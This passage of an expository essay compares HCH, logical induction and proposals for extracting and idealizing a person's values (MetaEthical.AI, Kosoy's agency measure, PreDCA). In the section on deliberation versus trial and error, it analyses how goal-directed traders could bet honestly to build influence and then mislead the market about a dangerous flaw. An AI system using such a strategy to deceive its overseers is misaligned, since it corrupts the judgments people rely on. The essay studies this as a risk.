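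6. Return a string drawn from the market's own distribution for that day, conditioned on the constraint. If the market ignored the program, there is no constraint.

The last step defines the market's distribution in terms of itself. To see how this can work, take a claim B and suppose that 10% of the draws give a program that names B as its constraint, 30% give a program that names "not B", and the other 60% impose no constraint. Leaving out the occasional string of coin flips, the market's probability for B must satisfy

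P(B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × P(B),

which gives P(B) = 0.25. The 60% without a constraint pass on the market's own opinion, so they have no effect on the result. In general, the programs react to the market's probabilities and the equation is much more complicated, but the oracle always supplies a solution.

Demski thinks of each program, or trader, as a strategy for using the oracle to answer questions. Some strategies mostly rely on the market and make small corrections, while others work out an answer from scratch.

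### Settling the bets

Every day, a trader spreads $1 over the possible strings. If the true string is x, the trader gives up the dollar and receives T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the share of the dollar it put on x and P(x) is the market's probability for x.

A trader that names B as its constraint puts its whole dollar on strings that satisfy B, in the market's own proportions. Each of these strings gets 1/P(B) times its market probability. If the market gives B a probability of 0.25, the trader receives $4 if B is true, for a net gain of $3, and loses its $1 if B is false. Multiplied by 0.25, these become a gain of 75 cents or a loss of 25 cents, the same as buying one share in B for 25 cents. To sell a share instead, the trader can put 75 cents on strings where B is false and spread the other 25 cents as the market does. It then gains 25 cents if B is false and loses 75 cents if B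 is true.

The new rule therefore reproduces the old trades, except that nobody can lose more than $1 in a day. A drawback is that the trades do not reveal what a trader believes. Suppose a trader thinks B is 60% likely when the market says 25%. Its expected profit is about 65 cents if it splits its dollar 60 to 40, and $1.40 if it puts the entire dollar on B, so it does best by betting as if B were certain. Such bets move the market in the right direction, but Appel points out that they make it hard to attribute beliefs to individual traders. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted to enter a person as a trader and infer the person's beliefs from the bets.

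### What Appel proved and what remains open

Appel's main result is that no trader within the time limit can exploit the market. *Oracle Induction Proofs* begins with the same step as the original theory, showing that if any trader could exploit the market, so could a weighted mixture of all programs and budgets. Appel calls this mixture the supertrader, and it has the same role as the trading firm in the original theory.

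However, the market is almost identical to the supertrader, differing only by the strings of coin flips and rounding errors in the oracle's estimates. On day 1, the strings of coin flips make up 1/16 of the market's distribution, so the supertrader can give no string more than 16/15 of the market's probability and can gain at most 1/15 of a dollar. On day 2 it can gain at most 1/31, and over all days less than 14 cents. The supertrader therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any single trader. This requires the oracle to have a longer time limit than the traders, but only polynomially longer.

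Appel conjectured that bounded oracle induction has all the desirable properties of logical induction, which would include self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues usually prove a property by describing a trader that could exploit any market without it. Nearly all of these traders risk at most $1 a day, or can run on a smaller scale, so their proofs carry over. Appel identified two proofs that need new traders: one about conditioning the market on additional axioms, and one showing that probabilities become unbiased when feedback arrives in time. Appel also conjectured that the two standards are not equivalent, with some markets exploitable under one but not the other. Neither conjecture appears to have a published proof or refutation.

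Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves something close to the missing result about bias, but with an unbounded oracle. The predictor in the paper sees a sequence of bits one at a time and combines all the hypotheses that a program with the oracle could compute. On any sequence, if forecasts are selected by their size in a suitable computable way, the predictor's average error on them converges to zero as their number grows. The general theorem for logical inductors guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Prediction is easier in Kusum's setting because the predictor learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

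Kusum's method shows why self-consultation helps. In some sequences, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The universal semimeasure, the uncomputable ideal from the first section, can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. Kusum considers a hypothesis that follows the rule for the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. An oracle program can compute this hypothesis, so the predictor cannot do much worse and must eventually follow the rule too. Similarly, a trader in Appel's method that has information about only one claim can bet on that claim and leave the other prices to the market.

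Kusum also bounds the expected number of forecasts that differ from such a rule by more than a given amount. The bound depends on the length of the rule's description. It is more informative than a statement about infinite time, but it does not show when the errors will occur.

Other recent work uses reflective oracles to model agents that learn about themselves and each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as part of predicting their surroundings. In a forum discussion, Cole Wyeth judged that one of its constructions is about halfway between the kind of predictor that Kusum studied and logical induction. These agents are mathematical ideals, so the results do not show how to start from a human.

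### One moment of a longer process

Demski sees HCH as a single moment of thought in the process that logical induction describes, however large the tree of copies is. When someone asks the next question, every copy in the tree is still the same person with the same habits.

Suppose the transit official's first attempt assigns tunnels and stations to different copies and misses the cheap solution that involves both. HCH will divide the problem the same way on the hundredth attempt. In bounded oracle induction, some strategies would consider tunnels and stations together, and they would make money whenever the market overlooked such a solution, but only if the right answers eventually became known. The market improves by getting feedback on some of its questions. A deductive process can provide that feedback more easily for a calculation about tunnels than for a judgment about which risks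 are worth taking.

Comparing the two notions of amplification is complicated because each market day is already at a fixed point of self-consultation. The sequence H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on approaches such a point by adding levels of consultation. At the fixed point, another level changes nothing, since a human consulting HCH is just HCH. From one market day to the next, the reasoner instead improves by learning better ways to use the consultations. Demski therefore suggests reading logical induction as a theory of how to go beyond HCH. He thinks such a theory is necessary because the human's job in HCH is hard, and nobody automatically knows the best strategy for every question.

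This process never ends, so it never produces a finished answer. The limiting prices would not serve as one either, because a result of Appel's implies that some trader could exploit a reasoner who posted them every day.

HCH is still much easier to apply to a person, because it needs only black-box access and doesn't require the person's beliefs to have any particular structure. But it relies on the person being competent, and no theorem gives them grounds to trust the result. At best, one could argue that each step from H₀ towards HCH is trustworthy. Logical induction has the self-trust theorem, but Demski knew no way to start it from a human, with or without the oracle. He said he would like a form of iterated amplification that learns to use consultation better over time, and an assumption about human deliberation that would also provide self-trust.

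### Whether a trader can consult the market

In the comments on the essay, Christiano questioned whether a trader could consult the market. As he understood it, a program with a bounded oracle could consult only programs with smaller oracles. Because the market's calculation includes the trader, the trader's oracle would be too small to consult the market. Nobody answered him in that discussion.

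The answer depends on the type of limit. Christiano is right about a tree with a budget. In the tree of 781 people, the budgets shrink from 780 to 155 and eventually to 0, so no question can lead back to itself. Appel's oracle applies the same time limit to every program in the chain, which allows circles. The market's rules explicitly permit traders to ask about its probabilities for the current day and earlier days.

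Demski's analogy therefore covers two different objects. A tree with a shrinking budget always terminates and has no strange solutions, but it only approximates the fixed point called HCH. Bounded oracle induction reaches a true fixed point each day, but its definition doesn't determine which one if there are several. Christiano added that he seldom thinks about versions of HCH with a limited tree and prefers versions such as HCHᴾ, where a prediction algorithm replaces the copies.

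### Deliberation and trial and error

In his main comment on the essay, Christiano distinguished HCH, which improves predictions through deliberation, from logical induction, which improves them through trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it selects for success at betting, which is not what anyone wanted from an amplified human. Deliberation is not guaranteed to work, but it lets the original person at least indirectly determine what the process aims for.

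He also expected goal-directed traders to take over a process of trial and error. The traders in logical induction include every program that runs fast enough, and some of these may be intelligent agents with aims. Such an agent could bet honestly for a long time to gain influence through its profits, then use that influence on a question it cares about. The simulated agent that reproduces a person's recorded behaviour to control the later deliberation poses the same danger.

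In the earlier example, suppose B is the claim that a transit design has a dangerous flaw, and B is true. The 10% of draws that name B come from honest programs, and the 30% that name "not B" come from programs that bet to get the city to build the design. The market therefore gives the flaw a probability of only 25%. The dishonest programs each lose $1 when B is shown to be true. A program with a budget of $1 and no earlier profits can no longer bet, but one with a budget of $5 could mislead the market four more times, and $20 of earlier profits would let it continue for another 20 days. These losses are finite, so the market still satisfies the theorem, but the city may have built the design after the first day.

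Demski replied that the boundary between deliberation and trial and error is not sharp. Weighing several hypotheses against the evidence by Bayes' rule is a form of trial and error, and any careful deliberator would want to do it. He agreed that the logical induction algorithm, which runs a great many programs without knowing which ones are useful, is not much help as a design for a real system. But he distinguished it from the logical induction criterion, under which revising beliefs rationally as one thinks means revising them in a way that is not too exploitable. Christiano hoped that a strong enough deliberator can keep the competing processes inside it under control, and Demski saw logical induction as a setting in which one can prove a version of this.

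This is a good answer to the claim that logical induction is just trial and error. It is a weaker answer to the worry about early influence, because the criterion, like the algorithm, allows any finite number of corrupted days. A reasoner could meet the criterion perfectly and still have been under a hostile trader's control on the one day somebody asked about the transit system.

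## Extracting a person's beliefs and goals and then idealizing them

Starting logical induction from a particular human requires knowing what that human believes. June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, both treat a person as an imperfect version of an agent with definite beliefs and goals. They propose to work out those beliefs and goals directly and then correct the imperfections. If this succeeded, nobody would need to simulate the person for centuries.

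Kosoy illustrated the idea with a patient choosing between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. The patient wants whichever works, and starts out 90% sure that homeopathy does. A controlled trial has favoured conventional medicine. When hurried, the patient doesn't work out what the trial implies and takes the homeopathic pill. Given time to think, the patient realizes that trials are evidence of what works and takes the conventional one. If most of the choices are hurried, an observer who only counts them would infer that the patient prefers homeopathy. But a wish to get well, combined with initial confusion about trials, explains both the hurried and the considered choices, and implies that the patient would prefer the conventional pill on full reflection. An observer can learn this from short episodes of thought without simulating a long one.

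### How MetaEthical.AI reads a brain

Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is a definition written as a computer program. Its introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. That is much more than the recorded inputs and outputs that Christiano's 2012 formalization needs. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the method, which goes roughly as follows:

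1. Describe the brain as a causal model, which specifies how each part affects the others and what would happen if someone intervened to change one. Nothing in this description refers to beliefs or wishes.
2. Look for decision algorithms that the brain could be carrying out. A decision algorithm has states made up of probabilities and preferences, and rules for getting from one state to the next.
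3. Choose the algorithm that explains the brain best. It should be a compact summary of how the brain changes, cover as much of the brain as possible, have coherent probabilities, and act sensibly given its preferences.
4. Work out what the algorithm's symbols refer to. The simplest refer to the brain's own sensations. Others combine these logically or causally, as in "the cause of this sensation".
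5. Correct the preferences by the person's own standards.

The second step requires the brain's states to keep matching the algorithm's. Suppose brain state 17 stands for "expects rain and wants to stay dry", and the algorithm moves from that state to "takes an umbrella". Then the brain state that state 17 causes must stand for "takes an umbrella".

Many algorithms could pass this test, so the third step is very important. Someone who takes an umbrella might expect rain and want to stay dry, or want to get wet and believe umbrellas leak. Ku's preference for coherent and sensible agents is a principle of charity, which philosophers have long used to interpret what other people say.

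### Correcting preferences by the person's own standards

People have preferences about what happens, but also about what to prefer and how to decide. The transit official may dislike trams because they grew up next to a noisy line, but also believe that private irritations should not affect public decisions. Ku calls such standards higher-order. The goal is to find the utility function that the person's decision algorithm would reach if it decided better by these standards, without unrelated distortions.

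Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. It is a correction if the official stops counting the noise because of the rule about private irritations, but a distortion if the official comes to love trams merely from seeing pictures of them every day. A commenter objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that such quirks are much of what makes someone unique. Under Ku's definition, the person's own standards decide which quirks to keep, so two people with the same quirk may get different results.

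Ku first tried to read the standards out of the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy. The final version simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, satisfies the person's standards well, and is relatively free of distortion. Unlike in the 2012 proposal, a continuation that became obsessed with something would carry little weight unless the person's own standards had led there.

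Combining the continuations requires a rule for merging many preferences into one. A reader pointed out that rankings of outcomes alone don't determine whether to choose a middling outcome or a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings should cover gambles too.

Wei Dai asked Ku two harder questions. He first asked what Ku's design offered over Christiano's 2012 proposal, which he liked because it assumed less about the nature of ethics. Ku's stronger assumptions did not convince him. He also observed that people's fundamental norms seem to leave their moral views very open, with much depending on their environment and the status games they play. Many people, he suggested, may now be in games that make them want to keep their moral views fixed rather than reflect further, and he asked how the algorithm would treat them.

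Ku replied that the method filters out influences such as status games, because it follows only correct reasoning from a person's norms. Simulating the whole person, as Christiano proposed, keeps those influences. To address the stronger assumptions, Ku suggested checking whether the theory programmed into the AI matches what people mean by "ought", and hoped that a theory could eventually correct itself.

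This deals with status games that only interfere with reasoning, but it does not fully answer Dai, because a status game can also shape the standards themselves. If someone's deepest standard is never to question the group's morality, a continuation that freezes its views meets that standard and so is not distorted under Ku's definition.

Ku reported that about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests, mostly the simpler ones, since code meant for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The program uses the length of the shortest possible description of something, which is uncomputable, and Ku would replace it with an approximation. The last post about the project on Ku's LessWrong page is a talk from April 2021.

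### The same choices with opposite preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified the main theoretical obstacle to this approach. They showed that a person's behaviour does not determine their preferences, even if one knows how the person would act in every situation and favours simple explanations.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which gives the value of each outcome, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into actions. A person's policy π is what the person would do in each situation. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

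Suppose the transit official always picks the design with fewer expected injuries. Design X would cause two injuries a year and design Y ten. Let R be minus the number of injuries. Two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of X | Value of Y | Planner's rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward R | −2 | −10 | take the highest | X |
| Anti-rational planner, reward −R | 2 | 10 | take the lowest | X |

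On the second explanation, the official wants people to get hurt and fails every time. More observations cannot distinguish the two explanations, because they agree on every choice the official could face. But they imply opposite things about what the official would want from an AI, and idealizing the official makes this difference matter more. Correcting the anti-rational planner's "mistake" of always choosing the lowest-value option produces an amplified official who competently seeks injuries and chooses Y.

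The same trick works for a planner with realistic human weaknesses. For any planner p, define another planner p′ by p′(R) = p(−R). Then p′(−R) = p(R), so p′ with reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with reward R. The description of the new pair is only a couple of minus signs longer, so a preference for short explanations barely favours the original.

Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate π, so their combined description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Some absurd explanations are only a few bits longer than that description. One has a planner that ignores rewards and just follows π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another has a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does. An accurate account of a human is probably longer, because it also has to distinguish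 the person's values from their biases.

This problem arises for anyone who wants to correct a person's errors without asking the person to do it. It does not affect HCH or the 2012 formalization, because both use only π and never divide it into goals and mistakes.

### Kosoy's measure of agency

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, agrees that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following precisely that policy. But Kosoy rejects the conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal a utility function, and proposes a measure of how much a policy resembles an agent. For a policy π and a candidate utility function U, it works out to

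score = (length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π by the standard of U) − (length of the shortest description of U).

A program's performance is its average result over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The policy's agency is its highest score under any utility function U, and the U that yields this score is the best candidate for the policy's goal.

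This method gives the absurd explanations low scores, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the official's whole policy takes 50,000 bits to describe, the goal of reducing injuries takes 200 bits, and the shortest program that reduces injuries as well as the official does is 450 bits long. Reducing injuries then scores 450 − 200 = 250. A utility function that rewards exact imitation of the official takes about 50,000 bits to describe, and so does the shortest program that satisfies it, so it scores about zero. The goal of increasing injuries also takes about 200 bits to describe, but the official is so bad at it that a trivial program of 20 bits does at least as well, so this goal scores about −180.

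The measure picks the sensible goal because it assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants. This is reasonable for most of what people do, but it can fail. For example, someone with an addiction may be extremely resourceful in getting a drug while sincerely wanting to stop.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* noticed that very capable agents can get surprisingly low scores. For example, a program that searched through a huge number of plans and took the one with the fewest injuries might need only 500 bits. It would do far better than the official but could score no more than 300. Kosoy was aware of this. She considers the version without computing limits a toy model and expects a realistic version to account for running time.

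Kosoy had also conjectured that a policy of this kind essentially determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function in situations the policy never reaches. Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated, since one can make the function zero after some action the agent never takes and leave it the same everywhere else. Kosoy suggested repairs, but another commenter then described two clearly different utility functions with the same best policy. This matters for an amplified human, who must often judge possibilities that the original person would never have considered.

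### Finding the person in the universe

Kosoy based an alignment plan called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) on this measure, and has since renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation. The plan relies on a theory that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, in which a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs the universe is running. For each hypothesis, the AI searches those programs for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor appears to be a hostile intelligence simulating the AI. Otherwise it identifies the human precursors, or just the user, and acts on their utility functions.

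This plan addresses two problems from earlier proposals. It tries to filter out the simulating agent that could have taken over the 2012 deliberation. The AI also gains nothing by changing what people want, because only people as they were before the AI existed count as precursors. However, when Kosoy set out the plan, there was no concrete method for telling humans from hostile agents, and developing one would need knowledge from outside computer science.

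The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Roughly, an agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome. But many people think some lives are worse than no life at all. When asked how the theory could then model humans, Kosoy gave the short answer "I don't know" and then offered several possible solutions. Kosoy regards this problem as the strongest objection to the theory.

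In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that it is still the best overview of the research, that work continues in several directions, and that there are more open problems than researchers. There is no finished algorithm that takes a person as input and returns a utility function.

### Evidence from inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, so an obvious reply is to look inside the brain. This rules out some absurd explanations. If the official's brain estimates the injuries for each design before choosing, it isn't just following a fixed list of choices. Ku's method uses this kind of evidence, and Kosoy's later theory similarly includes computations that the agent runs, which Kosoy compares to conscious thoughts.

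But a causal model of the official's brain does not settle whether the official wants injuries or wants to avoid them. The brain computes a number for each design and picks the design with the lowest number. With the same neurons, that number could measure something the official dislikes and sensibly minimizes, or something the official likes and perversely minimizes. Ku's method chooses the first description because it requires the agent to act sensibly given its preferences.

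A participant in the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk made a related point about thermostats. A metal strip that bends with temperature opens or closes a switch, but nobody can tell what the thermostat is for without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that people refer to outside things through the way they reason. Someone who reasons about the causes of their sensations is thinking about those causes, and this shows up in the brain. This plausibly explains how a person's thoughts can be about injuries, but one still needs charity to decide whether the person is for or against them.

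What people say about their choices is also evidence about their goals. Kosoy notes that someone who discovers a bias in their own behaviour usually concludes that the choice was stupid, rather than starting to wonder what they want. But speaking is also behaviour, and a perverse enough planner could turn a desire for more injuries into the words "I want fewer injuries". Using such statements as evidence therefore requires assuming that people tend to mean what they say, at least in certain conditions.

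Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observations alone cannot establish them, so their result doesn't prove that inferring preferences is hopeless. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and mostly get along. But a mistake in the assumptions would not produce wrong predictions. An early critic of Kosoy's plan pointed out that engineers can test a model of what someone will do next, but can't test a procedure that extracts values in the same way.

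Kosoy replied with a thought experiment about intelligent aliens. If thousands of brilliant people studied a cooperative alien species for generations, they would probably come to understand what the aliens value. If they could do the same for a second and third species, it should be possible to specify their method mathematically, much as one can specify how to infer physical laws from data. This is a good reason to think that some method exists, but the scholars would rely on charitable assumptions of their own, which the argument does not identify.

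### More than one reading of a person

Ku and Kosoy both look for the best description of a person as an agent. Christiano doubts that there is a uniquely correct one. In the exchange with Kosoy where he gave the committee example, he listed some simple ways people might lack fixed preferences. A person might consist of several processes with different goals. Their preferences might change over time or depend on which options are available. Their preferences about their own preferences might conflict, and how reflection resolves the conflict might depend on the order in which they think about things. He expected real people to be messier than any of these models.

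*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more general case against treating preferences as basic. It rejects the ideas that human behaviour is well described as approximately maximizing a utility function and that rational agency consists in maximizing one. Kosoy finds the claim that humans have no utility function deeply unconvincing, because people who learn that they have acted irrationally tend to change what they do, unless the stakes are too small to bother. This suggests that the irrationality comes from limited computation, limited information or noise. The argument is strongest for plain mistakes, like that of the patient who misunderstands medical trials. It has less force when a person is torn between two considered aims, because the person can learn about the conflict and still not know which aim to give up.

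Christiano extends the doubt to beliefs. Suppose the transit official says that a new signalling system is safe but avoids trains that use it. The official may believe it is safe and have an irrational fear, or believe it is dangerous and be loyal to colleagues. Different parts of the brain may also hold different estimates, with no fact about which of them is the official's belief. Christiano's condition for trusting one set of beliefs over another, epistemic dominance, should hold for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, so he does not choose among these explanations. The amplified official would have to take into account both the engineering reports behind the official's statement and anything the official had noticed that explains the avoidance.

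This avoids a risky choice, but "reasonable" still has to be defined. With a contrived enough rule, one could say that the pattern of someone's neurons encodes all the digits of pi and that the person therefore knows them. No amplified human could meet that standard. An additional reading of someone's beliefs gives the amplified human more to take into account, but readings of someone's goals can conflict. If R and −R are both acceptable readings, every choice that is better on one is worse on the other.

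### The five tests applied to extraction

Extraction needs more information than any approach covered so far. Ku's definition requires a complete causal model of the brain. Kosoy's measure could in principle use behaviour alone, but it needs to know how the person would act in every possible situation, and the full plan also has to locate the person within a hypothesis about the universe. Neither can work from a real person's answers to a limited number of questions.

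In Ku's program, fixed criteria and weights determine the result, so it avoids HCH's problem of answers that support themselves. But balancing compactness against charity differently could select a different decision algorithm. With Kosoy's measure, several utility functions may fit the same policy. Kosoy expects more ambiguity for imperfect agents such as humans, and thinks one could resolve it arbitrarily or by a cautious rule.

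The main attraction of this approach is that the result depends on the particular person. Ku does not expect all agents to share the same norms, and the corrections come from the individual's own standards. The risk is that the assumptions needed to separate values from errors reflect someone else's idea of a sensible person. Kosoy's theory is a definite example because it restricts what agents can want.

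Whether the result is more capable depends on how one uses the extracted goal. In Kosoy's plan, the AI supplies all the additional ability, so the person's slowness or ignorance does not limit the AI the way it limits a tree of copies. But an AI that pursues someone's goals very competently is not the same as that person after more thought, and it may be unable to explain its conclusions in terms the person would accept.

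Ku's reason for the person to trust each correction is that it follows from a standard the person already holds. But the person must also trust that the program has identified that standard correctly, and a mistake there may not change any prediction about what the person will do.

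## Whether a particular person can be placed inside a logical inductor

Demski said he did not know how to define a particular human's amplification in terms of logical induction. One obstacle is that the logical induction criterion does not restrict how a reasoner starts. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days never affects whether the market meets the criterion, a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations.

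Suppose two transit officials write down their probabilities every day for a year. One is 90% sure that a new tram line will pay for itself, the other gives it 10%, and they disagree as sharply about everything else. Make two copies of any logical inductor, and replace the first 365 days of one copy with the first official's probabilities and the first 365 days of the other with the second official's. Both copies are still logical inductors, and they are identical from day 366 onward. If that continuation is an amplified version of one official, it is equally an amplified version of the other.

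The theorem also implies that any logical inductor could follow the first official's year, including two that disagree forever about claims that can't be proved or disproved. Recording the official for longer would not help, since even eighty years is only about 29,000 days. The criterion alone therefore cannot make the result an amplification of anyone, so any connection to a particular person has to come from how someone builds the market.

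There are at least five natural ways to build a person into a logical inductor. Two have precedents. Christiano's market version of HCH scores a market on a person's answers, and a forum question concerns a trader with unlimited money and a fixed belief. The other three, and most of the conclusions about all five, are worked out here from the theorems.

### The person's probabilities as opening prices

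The first year's prices don't affect whether the criterion is met, but they can affect the later prices that the published algorithm sets. The algorithm sets each day's prices to balance the traders' orders, which can depend on every earlier price. One could therefore enter the official's probabilities as the prices for the first 365 days and use the algorithm from day 366. The result is a logical inductor, because the trading firm can win only a finite amount from the official and less than $1 afterwards.

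The official's year then affects later prices mainly through the traders' wealth. Suppose the official prices a true theorem at 10 cents. A trader who buys ten shares pays $1 and receives $10 when the proof appears, which leaves $9 more to bet with. A trader who shared the official's opinion and sold those shares is $9 poorer. The official's mistakes therefore move money to traders who bet against the official, which is a sensible way to correct errors but preserves little of the official.

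An old opinion survives only if some trader trades to preserve it. One trader on the list buys whenever a price falls below its level on day 365 and sells whenever it rises above that level, but it loses money each time the official turns out to have been wrong. It may keep some influence on questions that no theorem settles, but how much depends on its place in an arbitrary list of programs.

### The person as a heavily weighted trader

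A more direct method is to add the official to the trading firm as a trader with a large weight. Somebody would first have to turn the official's opinions into orders, for example by buying a claim when its price is below the probability the official gives it and selling when the price is above.

The official's influence on questions that theorems settle ends when the official's money runs out. An official with a budget of $90 who sells a true theorem at 10 cents loses 90 cents on each share and has nothing left after 100 shares. The forum question *what happens with logical induction when* asks whether a trader with infinite money who was convinced that Fermat's last theorem is false would spoil the market's probabilities for basic arithmetic. Part of the answer follows from the definition of exploitation. If that trader kept the price of Fermat's last theorem below 99 cents forever, anyone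 could buy one share a day after the proof appeared and gain at least a cent each time, so the market would no longer be a logical inductor, even if its probabilities for the rest of arithmetic were unaffected.

Questions that nothing ever settles are different, because there the official's probabilities can last forever. Suppose the official considers three levels of ridership, high, medium and low, of which exactly one must occur, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (To keep the example simple, assume that no theorem or observation ever rules one out.) A known construction adds a trader that pushes the three prices towards these numbers and has no budget. It works as follows:

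1. The algorithm chooses prices at which the whole firm gains less than $1 in total, whatever the ridership. The firm's other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so the official's trader can never be more than $3 ahead.
2. The official's trader buys only below the official's probability and sells only above it. By the official's own probabilities, its expected profit is therefore never negative.
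3. If it can gain at most $3 under high or medium ridership, which together have a probability of 0.8, its loss under low ridership can be at most 0.8 × 3 / 0.2 = $12. Similar limits apply to the other two cases.
4. Since its losses are bounded, it does not give any other trader unlimited profits, and the market is still a logical inductor.
5. If a price stayed away from the official's number, the trader would go on making profitable trades and would eventually be more than $3 ahead in at least one case. The prices must therefore converge to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

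Of the five methods, this one comes closest to amplifying a person, because the market also computes what the official's probabilities imply. Suppose a long calculation would prove that the tram is cheaper than the bus under high or medium ridership and more expensive under low ridership. The official has not done the calculation and guesses that the tram has a 60% chance of being cheaper. In the limit the market's probabilities are coherent, so its probability that the tram is cheaper is the sum of the official's probabilities for high and medium ridership, 50% + 30% = 80%.

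However, somebody had to decide that the ridership figures were the official's real opinion and the 60% was a mistake. They could instead have held the 60% fixed and let the market adjust the ridership figures. The official's probabilities do not determine which to correct, just as a person's behaviour does not determine which of their choices are errors. Holding the ridership figures fixed also means that the market never corrects them, however long it runs, so if the official's 20% for low ridership was a careless guess, it stays at 20%.

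A logical inductor cannot preserve complete certainty about a claim that its theory neither proves nor refutes. The limiting probability of a claim is 0 only if the theory refutes it and 1 only if the theory proves it, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. Suppose the official is sure that some claim is false, although the theory does not refute it, and the price falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. Together the shares cost less than $1, but they would be worth an unlimited amount if the claim were true. An official who is certain of an article of faith would therefore have to accept an amplified version with at least a little doubt.

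Another option is to choose the remaining traders to suit the official. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the method would work equally well with a smaller class of traders than all polynomial-time programs, such as linear-time programs, although the market would lose some of its good properties. One could admit only traders that use kinds of argument the official accepts. The result would then depend on the official's standards of reasoning as well as on particular opinions. But if the official didn't accept statistical arguments, for example, the market might never correct an error that only statistics could reveal.

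### The person's answers as the truths

The deductive process that settles the market's bets could output the transit official's statements instead of theorems. The market would then assign probabilities to the official's answers.

The simplest version treats whatever the official says as true, and it fails as soon as the official changes their mind. Suppose the official says on Monday that the tram is cheaper and on Friday that it isn't. Statements are never removed from a deductive process, so from Friday onwards it contains both a claim and its negation. No assignment of "true" and "false" fits both, so a trader's holdings no longer have any plausible values that could grow without limit. No trader can then exploit the market, so every possible sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion.

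The remedy is to record events, such as "on Monday the official answered yes". These records can't contradict each other, but they make the market predict the official's answers. Suppose the official tends to mistake products of two primes for primes and says that 91 is prime. A trader who bets that the official will say no, because 91 = 7 × 13, loses money to a trader who has noticed the official's habit. As the market improves, it therefore reproduces the official's mistakes more accurately.

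If the official also consulted the market before answering, the system would be the market version of HCH that Christiano defined. The answers might improve, but only because of how the official used the consultations.

The theorems about learning also concern infinite sequences, but a person can give only finitely many answers. Someone who answered 50 questions a day for 40 years would answer 730,000. After the last answer, nothing new can settle the market's bets on the official. A simulated official could keep answering forever, but building one requires the model of the brain that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

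### Conditioning on a description of the person

A logical inductor can also take a description of the official as an assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. They prove that a logical inductor conditioned on ψ is a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The same holds if the assumptions arrive one per day, so the description could be a growing record of everything the official says and does.

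The exception is necessary because early prices can be badly inconsistent. On day 17 the market might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents, which without the exception would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%. A detailed description of a person creates a worse problem. On any given day, the published algorithm gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, and a description of a brain would be an extremely long sentence. Until the description has a positive price, every probability conditional on it is 1 by definition, so the market would assign probability 1 both to the tram being cheaper and to it not being cheaper.

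Suppose such errors have disappeared, as the theorem guarantees they will. The market might then assign a 95% probability to the official believing the contractor's safety report and a 40% probability to the report being accurate. The 95% describes what the official thinks now, and the 40% is the market's estimate after taking the official into account, so neither number is the amplified official's opinion.

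The market does learn from the official, but it uses the official's beliefs only as evidence in setting its own probabilities. If the official has been right in about 80% of similar reports and no efficient method can predict which ones, the market comes to assign a probability of about 80% to the next report.

A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the sentence "after thinking for long enough, the official would conclude that the report is accurate". But writing that sentence in a formal language requires defining "thinking for long enough", which brings back the original problem. The available definitions, such as a long simulated deliberation or HCH, are the ones the inductor was meant to replace.

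### The market's expectation of HCH

The last method keeps HCH as the definition and uses a logical inductor to estimate its output. Suppose H is a program that simulates the official for an hour and always halts. The tree of 781 people is then also a program. If the tree's answer is a probability, the logical inductor can estimate it every day, as it could the result of the 2012 deliberation. For instance, its estimate of the probability the tree will give the contractor's report might be 0.7 before anyone has simulated any of the tree's members.

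This is more efficient. The market could learn, for example, that trees of officials nearly always reject reports with no raw data, and would not have to work through all five levels of the argument each time.

However, the market estimates only the tree's answer. Suppose a false but persuasive message from the bottom level reaches the top and leads the tree to give the report 0.95, although the report is wrong. The market's expectation still converges to 0.95. A trader that bet on a lower answer because of the error would lose money, because the tree's answer settles the bet, not the report's accuracy. The market therefore inherits every fault in HCH, including its dependence on how well the official divides up questions.

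The method also requires a tree of fixed depth. When the equation for unlimited HCH has several solutions, "HCH's answer" does not refer to a unique number, so the theorems about expected values do not apply.

### How far logical inductors can differ

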